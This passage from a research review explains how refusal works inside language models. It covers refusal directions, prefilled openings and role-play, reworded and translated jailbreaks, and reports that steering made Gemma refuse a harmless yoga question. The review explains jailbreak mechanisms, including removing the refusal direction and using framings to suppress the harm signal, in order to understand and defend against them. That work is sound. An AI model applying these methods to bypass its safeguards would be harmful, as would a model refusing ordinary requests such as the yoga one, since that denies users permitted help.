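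When Kwon added the harm direction only to tokens the model had written itself, refusal returned in at most 3% of cases. Adding it to the supplied words and the first token the model wrote restored refusal in only about 10%. For refusal to return more often, Kwon had to add the direction to the supplied words and several tokens after them.

Part of the effect was not specific to harm. In a larger test of the same intervention, the harm direction restored refusal in 48% of cases, while random directions of the same size restored it in 14% on average, ranging from no effect to 60%. The difference remained when Kwon fitted the harm direction on one set of requests and tested it on another (42% against 13%), so the harm signal has a partial causal effect.

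Kwon got a stronger result with a different vector, the average difference between the model's activations while it refused plain requests and while it complied after the opening. Adding this vector over the first half restored refusal in 74% of cases on new requests, while a random vector of the same size restored it in none. On harmless requests, it raised refusal only from 12% to 18%. The result is a little less impressive because Kwon computed the vector while the model was writing refusals, so it probably carries information about those words as well as about the decision to refuse.

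#### Two controls

Kwon's most dramatic result failed its control. Replacing the whole activation at the start of the reply with an average taken from harmful prompts restored refusal almost every time, but an average taken from harmless prompts restored it just as often. Any large replacement seems to stop the opening words from influencing the rest of the reply, after which the model defaults to refusing. The test therefore doesn't show that the model had lost a harm signal and that the replacement restored it.

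In the other control, Kwon stopped the first few tokens the model wrote from attending to the supplied opening. Refusal in Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 3% to 24%, and clearly harmful content fell from 51% of replies to 18%. Removing an equal amount of attention to other parts of the prompt had almost no effect, and neither did stopping later tokens from attending to the opening. So the model keeps complying partly because its first few tokens attend to the agreeable opening.

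The opening might suppress a mechanism that safety training built, or the model might simply continue the opening as it would any other text. To distinguish between these explanations, Kwon ran the same experiment on the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has had no safety training and so has no such mechanism. The share of replies with harmful content fell from 64% to 25% when Kwon cut attention to the opening, and stayed at 64% in the matched control. In the 7-billion-parameter base model, it fell from 68% to 30%, compared with 66% in the control.

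This is the best evidence that ordinary continuation produces the rest of a harmful answer. It agrees with the finding by Qi and colleagues that a model without safety training continues a refusal just as readily, and with the probabilities that Lyu and colleagues measured for both kinds of reply. Ordinary continuation also explains why the rest of the answer fits the request, since the request is still in the prompt. If this is right, the model is continuing text as it learned to in pretraining, safety training has added too little to interrupt it, and there is no reason to expect a special jailbreak mechanism behind the continuation.

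However, safety training had given the chat model a modest pull towards refusal, which the opening normally outweighs. When Kwon cut attention to the opening, the compliant continuation became less likely and refusal words became more likely. Refusal words gained an amount equal to 24% of what the compliant continuation lost in the chat model, compared with 3% in the base model. Kwon's data don't settle whether the opening suppresses the pull towards refusal or whether the chat model just refuses when it has nothing else to continue.

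The attention result also explains only part of the effect. About three quarters of the replies were still not refusals after the cut, so the opening must influence the model by other routes too. In the 7-billion-parameter chat model, the cut removed harmful content but did not bring refusals back. Kwon worked alone and ran the full set of experiments on only two models, both under 4 billion parameters. No other group has repeated the work yet. One strength is that Kwon reports the failed controls as well as the successes, and withdraws an earlier conclusion that the controls did not support.

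### Openings the model writes itself

In all of these experiments, someone other than the model wrote the opening words. After an adversarial suffix or a role-play framing, the model writes them itself, and the two situations may not be equivalent.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) compared how confidently models predict the next token in their own text and in text from elsewhere. They measured the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which is high when the model is unsure. Entropy was three to four times lower on text the model had written. When five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same questions, each was most certain of the next token when reading its own.

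A model can detect that supplied words are not what it was about to write without keeping a record of who wrote what. G. and Lindsey found an internal signal for how surprising the latest token was, given what the model had predicted, and changing that signal changed the entropy. A model's own words are rarely surprising by this measure, so Kolter's remark that a faked opening is "not internal to the model" is partly right.

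An opening that a model wrote itself could then influence the rest of its reply more strongly than a supplied one. If so, experiments with prefilled openings would understate this influence in jailbroken models. The difference was essentially absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. It probably matters little for Kwon's main results, which come from models near the bottom of that range, but more when applying those results to large models.

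Some recent models can also say when text in their reply isn't theirs. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, asked models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred small independent games or blockbusters, and then supplied the start of a reply that argued for the choice the model normally rejects. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.5 identified between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on where the researchers placed them, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. When the inserted text was a piece of reasoning, the model returned to its usual preference in 48.6% of cases, often without noting anything odd. The researchers chose harmless questions because, if a model had abandoned a harmful opening, they could not have told whether it had recognised the words as foreign or had simply refused.

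## Experiments that add or remove a refusal direction

Experiments on opening words begin after the model has started to comply. The best-known work on what makes it start is by Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. In each of 13 chat models, they found one direction in the residual stream that controls refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. This is the main evidence for the idea that refusal depends on a single direction.

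### Why the researchers gave up on a circuit

The researchers first looked for a "refusal circuit" rather than a direction, as they explain in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, a 2024 post that previewed the paper. They used activation patching and related methods to find the attention heads and neurons that contribute most to refusal. This gave them the rough outlines of a circuit but little insight into how refusal works. One difficulty had appeared in earlier experiments with Llama-2-7B-Chat. Arditi wrote in a comment that the model still refused strongly after the researchers switched off the heads that had seemed most responsible.

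They therefore moved from components to features. They hypothesized that many different harmful requests produce the same intermediate signal, and that once the signal is present, the model writes in "a sort of 'should refuse' mode". Requests for malware and for a defamatory article have little text in common, but if both produce the signal, the later layers only have to respond to that. The hypothesis predicts that erasing the signal will block refusal and that injecting it will cause refusal.

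The post also offers a reason, in hindsight, why the circuit search went badly. Further training seems mostly to adjust circuits that a model already has, and the researchers believed that refusal appears only in that training, so there may have been no new circuit to find. Their belief about refusal is doubtful. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that base models already refuse a good deal, and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. Safety training may have strengthened an existing tendency to refuse.

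### How they found the direction

The method starts from two sets of 128 requests, one harmful and one harmless. The researchers ran the model on each request and recorded its activations at the markers between the request and the reply. For each layer and each marker position, they averaged the activations $h(x)$ over the harmful requests and subtracted the average over the harmless ones:

$$r = \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmful}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{128}\sum_{x \,\in\, \text{harmless}} h(x)$$

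Averaging cancels most of what is specific to a single request, such as its topic or length, and keeps what differs between the two groups.

This produces one candidate direction for every combination of layer and position. A model with 32 layers and five marker positions would have 160 candidates. To choose one, the researchers tried the candidates on another 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. They wanted the candidate that best prevented refusal when removed and best caused it when added, with little other change to the model's behaviour.

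The final tests used new requests, which guards against a direction that was chosen by luck. The earlier version of the work gives stronger evidence on this point. According to the post, the researchers selected the direction only for its effect when removed, yet adding it also caused refusal, which the selection had not favoured.

### Removing and adding the direction

Removing the refusal direction from an activation deletes the part that lies along that direction and leaves the rest unchanged, including any other information it carries. For example, if an activation had only two numbers, (3, 4), and the refusal direction ran along the first axis, removal would turn it into (0, 4).

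Real activations have thousands of numbers, and the direction rarely runs along one axis, but the operation is the same. If $\hat r$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one, then:

$$h' = h - (\hat r \cdot h)\,\hat r$$

The product $\hat r \cdot h$ measures how much of the activation lies along the direction. In the example, it is 3. The direction can also be added to an activation. If harmless requests average 0 on the first axis and harmful ones average 3, adding (3, 0) to a harmless request's activation of (0, 4) gives (3, 4), which looks like the activation of a harmful request. Arditi and colleagues removed the direction throughout the model but added it at only one layer.

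The 13 models came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They normally refused nearly all of the 100 harmful test requests, but with the direction removed, they refused far fewer and often gave harmful answers. The researchers counted refusals by searching for standard phrases and used a separate classifier to check whether the replies were harmful.

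In tests on 100 harmless instructions, adding the direction made the models refuse ordinary requests. When the researchers asked Gemma 7B for three health benefits of yoga, it refused on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Removing the refusal direction had little effect on most of the models' test scores. On standard tests of knowledge, science and mathematics, the largest model in each family scored within 1.5 points of its original result. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Some of its questions concern misinformation and stereotypes, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss.

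The researchers also tested some models with and without their default system prompt, a standing instruction that developers place before the conversation, on a second set of 159 harmful requests. With the direction removed, Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests without the system prompt but only 22.6% with it. For Llama-2-70B, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The system prompt made little difference in the Qwen models. Llama-2's system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines, although further tests suggested that its wording is not the whole explanation. With the system prompt, these Llama-2 models could often refuse without the direction, so the direction is necessary for refusal only under some conditions.

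### A bottleneck

Removing the refusal direction stops the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. These experiments show that the direction controls refusal, but not how the model detects harmful requests or why a particular one failed to trigger a refusal.

Arditi and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that much of refusal depends on. They wrote in their post that they did not fully understand how the model computes this direction from harmful text, or how later layers turn it into the words of a refusal. The first gap matters more for jailbreaks, because a successful jailbreak may keep the refusal signal from forming, and knowing that the signal matters is not enough to predict which prompts will do that. In a preliminary analysis of one small model, they did find that an adversarial suffix weakens the signal along this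 direction.

*Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, a follow-up post, measures which early features most affect the refusal direction. For a prompt about hugging, a feature for sexual content had the largest effect. This is a plausible explanation of why a model might refuse an innocent prompt. The same approach could in principle show which feature goes missing when a jailbreak succeeds.

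### Many directions can control refusal

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for more directions that control refusal. They used an automated search for directions with the desired effects on refusal, instead of averaging activations, and penalised any that changed the model's answers to harmless requests.

The search found single directions with fewer side effects than those found by averaging. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the averaged direction lowered the TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing the searched direction lowered it only to 56.7. The averaged direction probably includes some information that has little to do with refusal.

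The search also found whole families of directions, which Wollschläger and colleagues call concept cones. Take two perpendicular directions, $b_1$ and $b_2$, that both control refusal. If every mixture of them in non-negative amounts also controls refusal, they form a two-dimensional cone:

$$C = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 \;:\; \lambda_1, \lambda_2 \ge 0, \text{ not both zero}\}$$

A two-dimensional cone is a quarter of the plane. The definition excludes negative amounts of a direction because they would push against refusal. The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. They checked each cone by drawing 256 random directions from it and removing them one at a time. As the cones gained dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked badly, and this began at fewer dimensions in smaller models.

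The directions in a cone might still all belong to a single mechanism. Perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent. When the researchers removed one, the other became weaker at later layers, because those layers mix the information again. They therefore set a stricter condition, that removing either direction must not change how strongly the activations point along the other at any layer examined. Several directions nearly met this condition and still controlled refusal, though the ones found later worked less well. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four of them together had more effect than removing the single averaged direction, but removing several averaged directions from different layers did not.

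Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. They may be right, but their evidence does not establish it. They optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated with the averaged direction, and they acknowledge that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms. The model may also never use these directions without intervention. The researchers partly addressed this concern by designing a prompt suffix to weaken one of the independent directions, and the suffix jailbroke the model 36% of the time. This shows that a prompt can affect that direction, but not how much ordinary refusals depend on it.

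Joad and colleagues examined whether refusal directions vary with the reason for refusing. They compared 11 categories of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Some concerned safety, such as hate speech and help with crime. Others concerned requests that were too incomplete to answer, exceeded the model's abilities or treated it as a person. The researchers computed a direction for each category by averaging, then compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is one for identical directions and zero for perpendicular ones. In Gemma-2-9B, most pairs scored 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were close to zero.

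Yet adding any of the 11 directions had almost the same effect: refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose together. At the main strength tested in Gemma-2-9B, every direction pushed both rates above 90%, which left little room for the directions to differ. The joint rise at weaker strengths is therefore better evidence that their effects are similar. The directions did differ in the style of refusal they produced. Some made the model stress that it is not human, some produced short expressions of confusion, and others produced moral objections.

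The models' features may explain how this could happen. Joad and colleagues found a small core of features that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features specific to one style or subject. The directions may be different mixtures of these features, and the shared core may produce most of the effect when a researcher adds any one of the directions. The study covered only two models, and it examined features only at the token just before the reply, so it could have missed differences that arise earlier.

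### How many directions are needed

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, by Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), asks a narrower question: how many directions does a researcher need in order to control refusal reliably? If $S(k)$ is the success rate with $k$ directions, the answer is the number $t$ at which improvement stops:

$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \;\text{ for } k < t, \qquad S(k) \approx S(t) \;\text{ for } k \ge t$$

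Wang and colleagues tested whether one, two, three or five directions were enough to control refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. Adding the directions and removing them both had to work, and a reply counted as a success only if it was coherent. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough in both models. They also found that different single directions could work about equally well, which agrees with Wollschläger and colleagues. A model can therefore have many directions that control refusal, even though a researcher needs only one.

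The single direction is best defended as a first approximation by how widely it applies. Using one vector per model, computed from a few hundred requests, a researcher can predict roughly what adding or removing the direction will do. This holds for a wide range of chat models that different companies trained by different methods. Few other findings about how language models work internally are as simple or hold as widely. The approximation is also easy to test, so researchers can find where it fails.

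It fails in some newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) presents a faster way to find several refusal directions and tests it mainly on Qwen3, a family of models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer to a plain harmful request.

| Model | Nothing removed | One averaged direction | One, Winninger's method | Three | Five |
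|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 65% | 77% | 75% | 96% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 20% | 80% | 73% | 72% | 94% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2% | 51% | 52% | 83% | 92% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 7% | 20% | 62% | 73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0% | 6% | 6% | 17% | 19% |

In the two smallest Qwen3 models, one direction accounts for much of refusal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a single direction accounts for little of it, regardless of the method used to find the direction. As a control, Winninger removed up to ten random directions. This had no effect on refusal in the two largest models, but in the smallest it raised harmful answers from 22% to 45%, so part of the effect of removing the refusal direction from that model comes simply from disturbing the model.

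Winninger takes this as evidence that larger models need several directions. Size can't be the whole reason, because Arditi and colleagues removed a single direction from a 72-billion-parameter model in the older Qwen family, and the model then gave harmful answers to 78% of requests in a standard benchmark. Winninger drew on the same benchmark but used different graders. The difference could come from newer safety training, or size might matter only in models that reason before answering.

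It is also unclear whether the extra directions have much to do with refusal. When Winninger added them to Qwen3-8B on harmless requests, the first direction caused refusal. The second did so for some requests but soon made the model write nonsense, and the others did little or nothing. Removing only the others, with the first left in place, was much less effective at stopping refusals. So Qwen3-8B may still have one main refusal direction, plus something else that keeps the model refusing after that direction is removed.

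Removing five directions from Qwen3-14B, the largest model, brought the share of harmful answers to only 19%, and the model's score on a general knowledge test fell for reasons Winninger could not explain. Five directions explain refusal in this model only slightly better than one does. Winninger also warns that the results can change with the instructions given to the language model that judges the replies.

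### Models that reason before they answer

A model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, can store a decision to refuse in that text as well as in its activations. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the two in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which normally refused all 100 of their harmful test requests. They pushed the activations away from refusal along an averaged direction and varied what happened to the chain of thought.

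| Chain of thought | Activations pushed away from refusal? | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 0% |
| Original, kept fixed | Yes, direction taken from the end of the request | 39% |
| Original, kept fixed | Yes, direction taken from the end of the reasoning | 43% |
| None | Yes | 70% |
| Written afresh during the push | Yes | 94% |
| Written during an earlier push, then reused | No | 48% |

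When the original reasoning was left in place, it already led towards a refusal, and the push often failed to overcome it. Deleting the reasoning made the push more effective. The last condition involved no direct change to the activations, but reasoning written under an earlier push still unlocked almost half of the answers. Prefilled openings have a similar effect.

Yang and colleagues conclude that refusal in a reasoning model depends on both the activations and the written reasoning, unlike refusal in ordinary chat models. The evidence that the reasoning matters is good, but the contrast with ordinary chat models is less convincing. Steering an ordinary chat model affects every word it writes, so the comparable condition is the one in which the reasoning model was steered while it wrote its reasoning. In that condition, a single direction worked 94% of the time, with part of its influence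 passing through the reasoning text.

The comparison with Arditi and colleagues is not exact, because Yang and colleagues shifted activations at one layer instead of removing the direction throughout the model. They tested one model, and compliance varied with the layer they chose. They also found that searching for standard refusal phrases caught only 36% of the refusals in a small hand-labelled set, so this method may undercount refusals in reasoning models. They instead used a classifier that agreed with the human labels 86% of the time.

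Their explanation does not cover Winninger's result. The Qwen3 models wrote their reasoning after Winninger had removed the directions, so no earlier reasoning could have made them refuse. Removing one direction was still not enough to stop the refusals in the 8-billion-parameter model. That model rebuilds a refusal from information outside that direction, either while reasoning or while answering.

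### Whether the direction stands for harm or for refusal

Arditi and colleagues computed their direction as the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. The models normally refused the harmful requests and answered the harmless ones, so the difference could reflect the harm in the request, the decision to refuse it, or both. Their experiments cannot separate these, because deleting a harm signal that refusal depends on would also stop refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does and that the direction may represent "harm" or "danger".

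Researchers at Anthropic have suggested that the direction may represent harm more than refusal. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, they found features for harmful requests in general, which receive input from features for particular kinds of harmful content. An average over many harmful requests would probably pick up this general signal.

Later experiments show that the direction does not control every kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues gave models harmless questions together with an instruction to refuse everything. Removing the direction for safety refusals did little to stop these refusals. Removing five directions fitted to ordinary, non-safety refusals did not control them either. It was ineffective in Llama-3.1-8B and made many replies incoherent in Qwen2.5-3B. This may help explain why Llama-2 kept refusing when its system prompt told it to be careful.

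Joad and colleagues found a similar limit. When they removed a safety direction, refusals on safety grounds largely disappeared, but the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or based on treating the model as a person. Another of their tests is harder to reconcile with this result. On a pool of refused requests, removing the safety direction overturned only 2% to 14% of refusals, while removing a direction averaged over all 11 categories overturned 70% to 87%. If the pool contained many safety requests, removing the safety direction should have overturned more refusals.

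Given these results, the direction could represent harm, or it could represent refusal on safety grounds specifically. The yoga example doesn't settle which. Gemma called yoga dangerous, possibly because the direction led later layers to process the request as harmful. But it may also have learned to justify its refusals by mentioning danger, whatever causes them.

The two readings lead to different explanations of jailbreaks. If the direction represents harm, a suffix that weakens it works by keeping information about the harm from the rest of the model. If it represents a decision to refuse, the model could still represent the harm and answer anyway, as Kwon's probe suggested it does after a prefilled opening. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* (2025) reports a harmfulness direction distinct from the refusal direction, so researchers can look for each separately.

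## Reading whether the model still recognises harm

When a jailbreak works, either the model's activations no longer represent the request as harmful, or they still do and the model answers anyway. In the first case the cause is in how the model processes the request, and in the second it is somewhere between that processing and the first word of the reply.

The refusal direction alone can't show whether a model still recognises harm, because that direction may mix harmfulness with refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* by adding harmful requests that models answer and harmless requests that they refuse.

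### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues noticed that chat models refuse far less often when the markers between the request and the reply are missing. This suggested that refusal sometimes forms at those markers, so the researchers compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, where the markers end. Both positions can attend to the entire request.

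At each position, they calculated one average activation for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They could then score any other activation $h$ by which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmful, refused}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{harmless, answered}})$$

The researchers call this score the model's "belief", but it is only a measure of similarity.

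They applied it to the wrongly handled requests, which were plainly worded and contained no jailbreak. At the last token of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered still resembled those for other harmful requests, and the activations for harmless requests that it refused resembled those for other harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, the activations instead grouped by whether the model went on to refuse. The researchers also checked neighbouring positions, but both kinds of mistake grouped by harm in every model only at the last token of the request.

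The researchers note another possible explanation for the result at the end of the prompt. The model may have misjudged these requests, in which case the activations there could still represent harm, but incorrectly. Grouping can't rule this out, so they ran an experiment.

### Testing what each direction does

The researchers computed a harmfulness direction using the averaging method that Arditi and colleagues used for refusal, but at the last token of the request. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity to the refusal direction is about 0.1, so the two are almost perpendicular. Yet adding either one to a harmless request makes the model refuse, so an ordinary steering test doesn't distinguish them.

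Zhao and colleagues used a task in which recognising harm and refusing would lead to different answers. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, such as making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

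The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing when combined with the ordinary steering test. Steering along this direction makes the model apologise when it responds to a request, but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request is harmful. The direction therefore can't simply favour one set of words, and both responses make sense if the model now processes the request as harmful.

The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. "No" was already the right answer, so a direction that favours negative words would leave it unchanged whatever the model's judgement. The researchers' conference slides show the test with a plainly harmful request. The model normally answers "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction changed this to "No". The direction probably just pushed the model towards a negative word, rather than making it judge the request harmless, which is what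 "No" literally means in this test.

A commenter on the researchers' online summary objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal, because a model that was really refusing would decline to answer the question. One of the researchers replied that the direction may produce refusal words directly, without any deeper decision to decline. Either way, the direction taken from the end of the prompt seems more closely related to refusal than to harm.

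Further training can also separate the two signals. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the harm signal barely changed.

However, the separation between the harm and refusal directions depends on the layer. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both directions throughout Llama-3.1-8B and found that they were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and differed most in layers 20 to 28. A researcher who looks only at the middle layers could conclude that harm and refusal share a single direction.

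### Jailbreaks that leave the harm signal in place

Zhao and colleagues examined three kinds of jailbreak: adversarial suffixes, persuasion, and prewritten templates that surround the request. The refusal signal was weak overall, but the harm signal stayed strong for some prompts. In their slides, they claim more broadly that models recognise jailbroken prompts as harmful but do not refuse them. The paper's abstract limits this claim to "certain" jailbreak methods, and the data support only the narrower version.

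A classifier based on Qwen2's own harm signal correctly identified 75% of the persuasion prompts that had jailbroken the model as harmful, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harm signal therefore survived in most of these prompts, but about a quarter no longer looked harmful by this measure.

#### Role-play framings

The most detailed evidence concerns role-play. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, tested four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 920 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench. They paired each request with a harmless one with the same topic and form, and placed both in four role-play framings. The models refused 41% to 99% of the harmful requests without framings, depending on the model and the collection. With the framings, the average refusal rate was 0% to 10%.

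The researchers calculated how the average activations for harmful and harmless requests differed, first without a framing ($r$) and then with one ($\delta$). Their score measures how much of the original difference remains:

$$\rho = \frac{\delta \cdot r}{\lVert r \rVert^2}$$

For example, if the difference is (4, 0) for plain requests and (1, 2) for framed ones, the score is 4/16, or 0.25. A score near one means the framing left the original difference almost unchanged. The table shows the scores in the last quarter of the layers for the three models that sometimes kept refusing.

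| Collection | At the request, refusal lost | Where the reply begins, refusal lost | Where the reply begins, refusal kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |
| HarmBench | 0.79–0.85 | 0.17–0.25 | 0.35–0.40 |

When a framing stopped a model from refusing, most of the difference between its activations for harmful and harmless requests remained at the request's tokens, but little remained where the reply begins. Chowdhury and colleagues call this "safety-relay attenuation" because the information seems to weaken between those two points.

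Some of the drop may have nothing to do with safety. The tokens just before the reply can attend to the whole framing as well as the request, so they may represent the request more weakly in every respect, including its topic, when it is a small part of a long prompt. Comparing this drop with the change in some harmless property of the request would show how much of the drop is specific to harm.

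The comparison between lost and kept refusals avoids this problem, since both groups had framings. But some of the kept-refusal groups contained fewer than ten requests. The models also refused with scores as low as 0.26, so they can refuse with much less than the full signal. This would be consistent with a threshold below that level, although group averages can't establish one.

The setup was also flawed, because the plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a short system prompt that the framed ones lacked. But Gemma had no system prompt in either condition, and its AdvBench scores still fell from 0.80 at the request to 0.11 where the reply begins. The missing system prompt is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

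#### Putting the signal back

To test whether the weakened signal matters, Chowdhury and colleagues added the lost difference back just before the reply. At the best settings, this restored refusal in every case. However, they had calculated the difference from the same requests they tested it on.

They tested a related edit on 258 held-out requests, though most had appeared in their earlier analyses. They shifted the activations towards the average for prompts without the fictional scenario. This reduced harmful answers by 13 to 72 percentage points, depending on the model, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The edit makes models more likely to refuse in general, so the return of refusal doesn't show that information about harm also returned.

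In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers traced part of the effect to three attention heads. When they replaced these heads' output with what the heads produce without the scenario, harmful answers fell by 56 points. Doing the same to randomly chosen heads did not have this effect. The researchers suspected that the three heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing one, but the results changed with the wording of the instructions and didn't confirm this.

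The effect of each part of a framing also depends on the other parts. Across three models, a persona, a scenario or a set of task instructions used alone raised the rate of harmful answers from 14% to between 18% and 26%, while all three together raised it to 80%. A small addition to a prompt can therefore have a large effect because of what the prompt already contains, and the added words alone would not explain it.

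### Attention heads that stay active

Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for signals in individual attention heads that survive jailbreak attacks, in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*. They needed requests that a model refused when asked plainly but answered under attack. Of about 10,000 attack prompts, including adversarial suffixes and rewritten requests, only 176 met this condition for Llama-3-8B and 378 for Llama-2-7B.

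They measured how strongly each head's output at the end of the prompt contributes to the refusal direction. They then picked out the heads that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests and sorted them by what happens under attack.

| | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Heads examined | 416 | 480 |
| Respond to harm, stable under attack | 80 | 43 |
| Respond to harm, weaker under attack | 21 | 20 |
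| Respond to harm, stronger under attack | 17 | 19 |

Most of the weakened heads are in the first four layers, while the strengthened ones are mainly in the middle of the model. The exact counts depend on the cutoff the researchers chose. Slightly different cutoffs give between 7 and 45 weakened heads in Llama-3-8B.

The weakened heads have a clear causal effect on refusal. When Yin and colleagues pushed eight of them away from refusal on plain harmful requests, the share of requests the model answered rose from about 0% to 95% in Llama-3-8B and 82% in Llama-2-7B. When they did the same to about 20 random heads, the shares were only 4% and 10%. The researchers note that this is one sufficient way to stop refusal, and not necessarily how real attacks do it. Their intervention is also stronger than weakening the heads, because it pushes them against refusal.

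It is less certain that the strengthened heads still detect harm. The researchers split each head's response into the part due to the original request and the part due to the words the attack added. The weakened and strengthened heads responded to the request in much the same way, but the added words lowered the response of the weakened heads by about 1.5 standard deviations and raised that of the strengthened heads by about as much. The strengthened heads may therefore be detecting text that looks like an attack. The stable heads seem more likely to still recognise harm, but the causal experiments covered only the other two groups.

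Under attack, average activity in the middle layers was also 44% lower than for plain harmful requests in Llama-2-7B and 28% lower in Llama-3-8B. When the researchers suppressed the strengthened heads, it fell by a further 18% and 14%, so most of the remaining activity came from elsewhere. This measure ignores sign, so activity against refusal counts the same as activity in favour of it. Yin and colleagues also used the refusal direction throughout, so the surviving activity may be a remnant of the refusal signal rather than a separate signal for harm.

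### When the harm signal is weak or missing

In other jailbreaks, the model no longer seems to recognise the harm. Chua and colleagues measured the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal at the end of the prompt for three kinds of successful jailbreak. They also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the reply. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B, and the results for Qwen2.5-7B were similar.

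| Jailbreak | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals in the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Present | Weak | Strong |
| Request reworded | Weak | Present | Strong |
| Request disguised as code | Weak | Weak | Moderate |

The persona result agrees with the role-play study. When the request is disguised as code, the activations before the reply resemble those for harmless requests, so the model appears not to have recognised the harm.

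The reworded requests are the most puzzling, because the refusal signal was present and the model answered anyway. This doesn't fit Chua and colleagues' summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Perhaps the signal was too weak to produce a refusal, or perhaps the direction responds to something else in these prompts.

The harm signal rises again once the model is writing the answer. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model recognises harmful content while generating it, and they designed a training method that couples the harm and refusal signals. This rise isn't very surprising, since the harmful text is now explicit and the researchers fitted the harm direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones. More interestingly, the refusal signal also rose, yet the model continued answering. Late recognition can sometimes still help, as in the jailbreak where Claude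 3.5 Haiku began to answer before it recognised the request and later returned to refusing.

#### Translated requests

In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) studied how well models recognise harm across languages. They translated 385 harmful requests and 385 matched harmless ones into 18 languages and tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about 8% of the harmful requests in the languages with the most training data, such as English and Chinese, but over 70% in languages with less.

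Each language had its own probe, tested on how often it scored a harmful request above a harmless one. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the probes achieved at least 85% in most languages. These included Turkish and Hindi, where the models had less training data and refused less often. In those two languages, the models had information about harm but often did not refuse. In Yoruba and Zulu, which have very little training data, the probes fell towards chance in the later layers.

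The Yoruba and Zulu results might show that the model failed to understand the request, not that it failed to recognise the harm. Ifebi and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful whenever a classifier did not label the reply a refusal. They discarded incoherent replies, but checked only the language, characters and length, so a fluent but irrelevant reply would still count as a success. If the model hardly understood the request, it may not have given a harmful answer that needs explaining.

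They also claim that writing a language such as Korean in Latin letters destroys the harm signal before it can reach the refusal mechanism. Models often complied with requests written this way, but the plotted probe results come from ordinary translations, so the evidence for this claim comes from the models' behaviour, not their activations.

Their explanation for the other languages is that the model represents harm along a different direction in each language, so the signal doesn't line up with the refusal direction. The harm directions for the lowest-resource languages were almost perpendicular to the English one, and those for high-resource languages were 40 to 65 degrees from it. But the models usually refuse in high-resource languages despite these large angles. Fitting thousands of numbers to a few hundred prompts also makes the directions noisy, so they look further apart than they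 are.

### What the probes detect

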